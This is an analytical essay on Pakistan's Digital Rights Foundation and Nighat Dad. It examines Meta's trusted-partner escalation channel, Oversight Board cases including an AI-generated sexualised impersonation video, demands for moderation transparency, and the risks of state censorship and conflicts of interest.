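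DRF's median of 3 days on Facebook and Instagram is more than three times Meta's worldwide figure. The two organisations may start and stop counting at different points, and DRF's figures are for a later year. DRF may also send harder cases than most partners, since harassment that depends on local codes of honour takes longer to judge than an obvious death threat. Or Meta may be slower with reports from Pakistan. Publishing the figures by country and type of abuse would help separate these explanations.

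For some organisations, the main problem is getting any answer. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) examines the appeals that 7amleh sent Meta over five years, mostly to reverse what 7amleh considered wrongful penalties on Palestinian users. Meta did not respond to nearly half of the 2,828 appeals. Users chose to report these cases, so they are not a random sample of Meta's decisions, but that matters less for the response rate, which covers all of 7amleh's appeals.

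### Proof of danger

Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) criticised the trusted-partner channel in a case that Meta had referred to the Oversight Board. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In its comment, *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), submitted on 3 February, DRF accepted that the account was abusive but criticised how platforms treat both banned users and victims.

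DRF's most serious complaint was that platforms often ask trusted partners for extensive evidence of imminent physical harm before removing a post. DRF argued that such evidence often exists only after the violence has happened. In a similar case, an anonymous partner told Internews that it had reported posts falsely calling a man a member of ISIS, and Meta replied that they broke no rules. Meta removed the posts only after someone killed the man and the partner sent a news article about his death.

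DRF also complained that platforms discount what partners know about local politics, religion and language. Another partner in the Internews review had tried to explain that "go kiss him" meant "kill him" in a particular conflict, and said Meta was not interested. As with the wedding photograph, reviewers needed local context to understand the content, but here a local expert had already supplied it. If reviewers ignore such explanations, the channel loses much of its advantage over ordinary reporting.

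Meta still has good reason to check partners' reports. It has hundreds of partners around the world, and some will make mistakes or take sides in a local dispute, so removing every post they called dangerous would silence some legitimate speech. But Meta can check a report without requiring proof that an attack is about to happen. In the student's case, a reviewer could ask whether the post identifies her and whether people nearby would read it as a call to punish her.

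DRF also said that platforms often give low priority to abuse that resurfaces months or years later, or treat it as outside the channel's scope. But a stranger can recirculate an old photograph at any time, and its age will not matter to the family of the woman in it. Meta generally adds no strike to an account for a post more than 90 days old, or more than four years old if the violation is severe. That limit applies only to account penalties, so it does not justify leaving an old threat online.

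DRF's last complaint about the channel was that a new portal for partners' reports was slow and that it was unclear how staff ranked or judged cases. Some partners had asked Internews for standard forms and a way to track their reports, and Meta said in 2023 that it was developing templates. DRF's experience suggests that better forms do not help much if there are too few people to read the reports.

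In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), decided on 4 June, the Oversight Board upheld the ban but said it was "seriously concerned" that Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly. The journalist got Meta to act by complaining to employees she knew there. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that called her a "whore" but missed both bullseyes, which it found only after staff escalated the matter again. The Board said a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

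This supports DRF's concern about slow responses to threats, and it shows that personal contacts still mattered years after Internews criticised them. It does not test the trusted partner channel directly, because the journalist went to employees instead. Because Dad sits on the Board, its agreement with her organisation carries less weight than a finding by an unconnected body. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, its first review of an account ban.

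### Cases the channel does not reach

Even if each of the 221 escalations came from a different new case, they would cover only about 7 percent of the helpline's cases. DRF referred far more people to the cybercrime agency, including 79 percent of those who reported online harassment. Many callers have problems that removing a post cannot solve. In 2025, for example, the helpline recorded 672 complaints of financial fraud and 600 of hacking. Platforms can restore a hacked account but cannot return money a caller has sent to a swindler.

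WhatsApp accounted for 34 percent of cases but apparently only four escalations. Because only the people in a conversation can read its encrypted messages, a classifier on the company's servers cannot scan them for threats in any language. Photos and videos that disappear after one viewing also make it hard for victims to keep evidence. Better Urdu moderation would therefore do little for many of the people who call DRF, even if it helped users of Facebook or TikTok.

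The escalation figures come from DRF, which chose which cases to send, recorded the results and published them in a report that Dad helped edit. The platforms have not released matching records. Four escalations are too few to show that WhatsApp is reliably quick. The Facebook and Instagram averages are better supported, but a few unusual cases could still change them considerably from one year to the next.

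The helpline's totals are also a poor guide to whether a type of abuse is growing. Dad warned in April 2026 that "AI is scaling harm at speed", Dawn reported, but the helpline recorded fewer cases of deepfakes and other AI-generated abuse in 2025 than the year before. DRF says its monitoring of social media shows such material spreading. Reports to the helpline could fall even as this material spreads if people increasingly make fakes about public events while fewer private victims call for help.

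### Who does the work

Meta does not pay trusted partners for their reports. One partner told Internews that partners were helping Meta do its job, and that the company should be grateful to them, not the other way round. One partner recalled a Meta employee saying that the programme made no money, and replied that fire escapes make no money either. The partners who reported most often had projects funded by bodies such as the European Commission and the US State Department, so Internews concluded that public aid money was in effect subsidising Meta.

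The work also strains staff. DRF questioned one helpline analyst with about five years' experience. She gave the highest possible score for how strongly difficult cases affected her and a low score for her chances to recover between calls. This is only one person's response, but she spends her days listening to distressed callers and then arguing with companies on their behalf.

Meta says that since 2021 it has given grants to roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. It describes the grants as support for the organisations, not payment for a service. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received a grant by then, and some did not want Meta's money because it would make the company harder to criticise.

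DRF accepts a role in escalation but says civil society should not bear the responsibility alone. Some of the work belongs with a local organisation, because a woman hiding abuse from her family may trust DRF more than Meta, and DRF can also give her legal advice and counselling. But Meta could employ people to explain what an Urdu caption means in Pakistan, which could also help users who have never heard of the helpline.

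## What Dad and the Foundation demand, and the objections

DRF's main demand is that platforms publish figures for each country on how much abuse they find, what they do about it, how quickly they respond and how many escalations succeed. These figures would help explain why DRF waits so long for answers from Meta.

In March 2026, Rija Ahmad went further in the Digital Rights Foundation's magazine, proposing that the law require regular reports on response times, takedowns and appeals, broken down by language as well as by country. Reports on Pakistan would then show poor results in Pashto even if results in English were good.

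These figures would reveal wrongful removals more clearly than missed abuse. If users won far more of their appeals in Pashto than in English, Meta would probably be removing too many innocent posts in Pashto. A low takedown rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that people post little abuse or that the software misses most of it. To find out, Meta would need Pashto speakers to check a random sample of posts.

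DRF also wants the companies to use more training data and better tools for regional languages, which would address the shortage of labelled examples in Urdu and Pashto. Platforms hold much of the data, and Ahmad cites a report that some refused to share it with researchers building moderation tools for low-resource languages, or charged them exorbitant fees.

Staff with local knowledge would help a company write rules that cover harms like the reposted wedding photograph. They would also help in a crisis, when abuse spreads faster than a distant team can learn what it means. Ahmad suggests that governments set up advisory councils of women's rights groups, journalists, linguists and technology experts. DRF also wants dependable reporting channels, so that victims do not have to rely on a slow portal or on knowing someone at Meta.

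### What Meta publishes now

In March 2026 Meta switched its integrity reports from quarterly to half-yearly, so the public may wait longer to learn of a problem. In its first half-yearly summary, Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled wrongful removals late in 2025, but it did not say which countries or languages the bug affected. Meta does give country figures for posts it restricts under local law. The worldwide total of these posts fell from over 35 million in the first half of 2025 to over 27 million in the second, mainly because of fewer automated blocks in Indonesia.

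The Oversight Board has asked Meta for almost exactly the data DRF needs. In a case about a Punjabi-language post from India, it urged Meta to publish error rates by country and language for each of its rules. In late 2023, Meta was still working out how to define accuracy. The Board also asked how long decisions took in each country and language under the systems that protect some posts from mistaken removal. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta classed that request as "long term" and said it was still validating the data.

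Meta says it is implementing or exploring 80 percent of the 326 Oversight Board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The Board's own count was 74 percent of 317, including work in progress and things Meta said it already did, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. Neither figure measures how much has changed for users. Meta marked only 21 of the 89 entries in its progress report as complete.

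A recommendation can be marked "complete" even when Meta has done much less than the Board requested. For example, the Board recommended that Meta publish the number of accounts, pages and profiles it restricts, by region and country. Meta published account figures for European Union member states, where the law requires such reports, and closed the matter.

The Board's other recommendations have helped users somewhat. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta now notifies nearly everyone whose post it restricts under local law. This partly answers Dad's complaint about opacity, but it does not help someone whose report of abuse Meta ignored.

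### The AI-made video

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns an eight-second video that an Instagram user posted in September 2025. The video, apparently made with AI, shows a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day but ranked it too low for human review. Two users reported it and one appealed, but nobody at Meta looked at it. The user who appealed then told the Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account.

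When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists decided that the video broke no rule and restricted it to adults. Meta bans intimate images shared without consent, but only if there is some sign that consent was lacking. A report from the woman would have been enough, and one from a trusted partner could have been. Without either, Meta said it had no indication that she was a real person.

The case came from Latin America, but the problem was familiar to Digital Rights Foundation (DRF). In *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026), submitted on 26 February, DRF argued that the harm came from the lack of consent, however much nudity the pictures showed. A helpline caller had told DRF of an actor whose brother knew that pictures of her were fake but said he would kill her if anyone else saw them. Neither restricting the pictures to adults nor labelling them as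 AI-generated would have protected her.

DRF asked Meta to presume a lack of consent when there are credible signs that someone has used AI to sexualise a private individual. It wanted Meta to have human reviewers check such reports quickly, stop the reported post from spreading in the meantime, and block new copies. It also asked for a separate reporting category and priority channels for trusted partners.

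The Foundation opposed stricter rules for certain countries only, because it knew through its helpline of Pakistani women living in Italy or Britain who were killed there or after being forced to return to Pakistan. Dad has said platforms cannot take a "one-size-fits-all approach" to speech and harm. These positions are consistent if Meta applies one rule about consent everywhere but uses local knowledge to judge how a picture could harm someone.

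On 23 June 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It quoted DRF's argument that an age restriction can amount to dismissing the complaint, and it made three recommendations:

- Meta should treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign that consent is lacking.
- Users should be able to name trusted friends or relatives who can report intimate images for them.
- Reporting forms everywhere should list this kind of impersonation separately from nudity and harassment. Meta's specialised form for intimate images was then available only in Texas and Florida.

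The first recommendation is narrower than DRF's presumption, since a reviewer would look at captions, comments and reports for evidence that the video showed a real person. The second would help a woman in Pakistan only if she had someone safe to name, and some women are in danger from their own families. The Board expected trusted partners to be of little help in such cases because there is so much of this material. None of the three recommendations would remove the wedding photograph, although the Board noted that even fully clothed images can lead to violence in some communities.

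Meta said it would remove the video within seven days. By 22 September it had adopted none of the three recommendations and listed them all as "assessing feasibility", according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026). It had in effect rejected the first, saying the new signal was unworkable and could lead it to remove images people had shared willingly. On the second, it said it could not reliably check whether a friend had permission to report.

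The Board had made a similar recommendation about AI images in 2024. Meta updated its rule to mention AI-generated imagery and marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete. The Board disagreed because Meta still did not treat the use of AI as a sign that consent was missing. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video and technology, told the Board in the same case that Meta had not meaningfully implemented any of the Board's four recommendations from 2024. Its comment, in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), also asked platforms to publish error rates, removal times and differences between languages.

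DRF got the video removed, and the Board's recommendations included some of DRF's ideas, but Meta had not changed the rule. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but can decline its broader recommendations.

### Pressure from Colombo and Brussels

Groups in neighbouring countries can press harder by acting together. In January 2025 DRF met Digitally Right from Bangladesh and Hashtag Generation from Sri Lanka in Colombo, where they formed the Digital Accountability Collective South Asia (DACSA). Its launch statement, published by DRF as *New Digital Accountability Collective in South Asia urge for stronger platform governance* (2025), accused technology companies of dropping safeguards to suit the new US administration. It objected especially to relying more on user reports, which leaves victims to find and document the abuse themselves.

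A regional group can show that a failure is not limited to Pakistan, but it cannot fine Meta. The EU can, under its Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and disclose how they moderate content. DRF and six other organisations therefore planned a shared base in Brussels, the Global Majority House. The others included the Palestinian group 7amleh, the Myanmar Internet Project and a research centre in Argentina. Jahangir (2024) reports in *Advocates and Researchers Set Up “Global Majority House” in Brussels* that they were particularly interested in the law's provisions on complaints and access to data. They also hoped to draw attention to the moderation of minority languages spoken by diaspora communities in Europe. 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, mentioned possible lawsuits.

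Dad told Dachwitz that platforms might apply some DSA requirements globally because they had to meet them in Europe anyway, and that she would welcome this, especially for transparency. She pointed to the EU's data protection law, which influenced laws in South Asia.

Meta's progress report so far gives this hope little support. It shows that Meta publishes more detail where the law requires it and used its European figures to close a request for figures by country. The DSA requires figures on moderation staff and accuracy only for the EU's official languages, so even if Meta published the same tables worldwide, Urdu would be missing unless Meta chose to add it. The Brussels office could still help, for example by getting regulators to ask how platforms protect Urdu speakers in Europe, but Ahmad's proposal for a reporting law would address the gap more directly.

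### Regulation can become censorship

The Pakistani state, which would have to pass any reporting law, already uses internet laws against its critics. A 2025 amendment to the 2016 Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) set a prison term of up to three years for spreading false information likely to cause fear or unrest. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Farhan Mallick, founder of the online news channel Raftar, under PECA. Sarwar and colleagues blame misuse of PECA for much of the pressure on journalists in Pakistan, which fell from 152nd to 158th of 180 countries in the 2025 World Press Freedom Index.

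Governments can also silence people without prosecuting them. During the May 2025 conflict, India ordered platforms to block Pakistani news channels and public figures for users in India. X said the orders it received covered more than 8,000 accounts, and that most did not identify the offending posts.

Dad accepts the objection. She told Dachwitz that only governments have the power to hold companies accountable, but asked, "who is watching the watchers?" She said civil society groups, academics and activists should watch both governments and companies. She added that this often puts her at odds with people from countries with a stronger rule of law, who have less reason to fear that their governments will use such rules to silence dissent.

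It is a reasonable answer where such groups can work freely, but a government that jails journalists can also intimidate DRF. Under such a government, a law that makes platforms publish error rates is safer than one that makes them remove posts officials consider false, because it gives officials much less control over speech. Ahmad's advisory councils would be riskier, because the government could choose the members. DRF has a similar difficulty in its own work, since it criticises PECA but has cited Pakistani law when asking YouTube to remove posts.

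Better figures could also reveal pressure from governments. When officials complain about a post, Meta first checks it against its own rules and, if it breaks them, removes it everywhere. Such removals apparently do not count in Meta's country figures for posts restricted under local law. For EU states and Türkiye, Meta publishes more detailed figures on government requests. Similar figures for Pakistan would show more of the private dealings between governments and platforms that worry Dad.

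### More removals, more mistakes

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company's earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta stopped scanning for less severe violations and focused its automated systems on offences such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Meta gave no error rates or examples of overreach. The figures DRF wants would help test both Zuckerberg's claim and Dad's.

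He has a point, as the mass removal of posts containing *shaheed* showed. But the harm a mistake does depends on the kind of post. If Meta wrongly removes an AI-made video that a woman shared of herself, she can appeal and confirm that she agreed to it, whereas her relatives may see a fake that Meta leaves up before she knows it exists. The Board accepted that a presumption against such images would sometimes remove consensual ones, but judged that leaving up non-consensual ones would do more harm. That reasoning does not apply to political speech, where a presumption in favour of removal would silence people whom voters need to hear.

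DRF's request to stop posts from spreading before review could also be abused. An organised group could falsely report a journalist's videos and keep them out of sight for days. Limiting the measure to sexualised images with some evidence of impersonation, and setting a short deadline for review, would reduce this risk.

### Could AI do it more cheaply?

Meta might not need many more Urdu speakers if its new AI systems work well in Urdu. In its decision on the video, the Board quoted Meta's claim that these systems can "increase capacity in any language". A model can process far more posts than a human team for the same money, which matters most in languages for which a company would otherwise hire almost no reviewers.

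Dad does not reject this. In her foreword to the helpline's report for 2025, she wrote that DRF should explore using AI itself, for instance to detect threats earlier. But she also wants people with local knowledge to shape the rules, and the Instagram case supports her. Meta's software found the video, and the failures came later. Nobody reviewed the video at first. When specialists did, they found no sign that consent was missing, and a model that applied the same rule perfectly would also have left the video up.

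A few dozen people who know Pakistan could write test cases for an AI model, check a sample of its decisions and explain new threats to the people who maintain it, while the model moderated most of the posts. If published results then showed that it handled Urdu posts well, DRF's case for hiring many more reviewers would be much weaker.

### Dad's seat on the Oversight Board

Dad's seat on the Meta-funded Board could lead her to be lenient with the company that ultimately pays for it, or to favour the arguments of her own organisation. When she joined in 2020, she said she believed in the Board's "power, influence & independence" (Dawn, *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content*, 2020).

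The Board's rules allow the arrangement. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) require members to disclose a job with an advocacy group that regularly comments on Meta's policies, and to withdraw "when appropriate" from matters that involve the group's interests or positions. The Board's website lists Dad as DRF's executive director, but the Board generally does not name the members who withdraw from a case. The trustees need Meta's consent to change the provisions on conflicts of interest, though Meta may not withhold it unreasonably.

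In the Instagram case, the Board repeatedly cited a comment from DRF and adopted part of its reasoning. A panel of five members prepares each decision and a majority of the full Board approves it, so Dad could have voted even if she was not on the panel. The Board did not say in its published decision whether she took part. It might well have reached the same result without her, since other groups and experts made similar arguments.

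DRF's continued criticism is some evidence that her seat has not made the organisation timid. It is weaker evidence of how she votes, which the Board keeps confidential. If the Board named the members who withdraw from each case, outsiders could check whether she stays out of cases in which DRF has taken a position, without the Board revealing its discussions.
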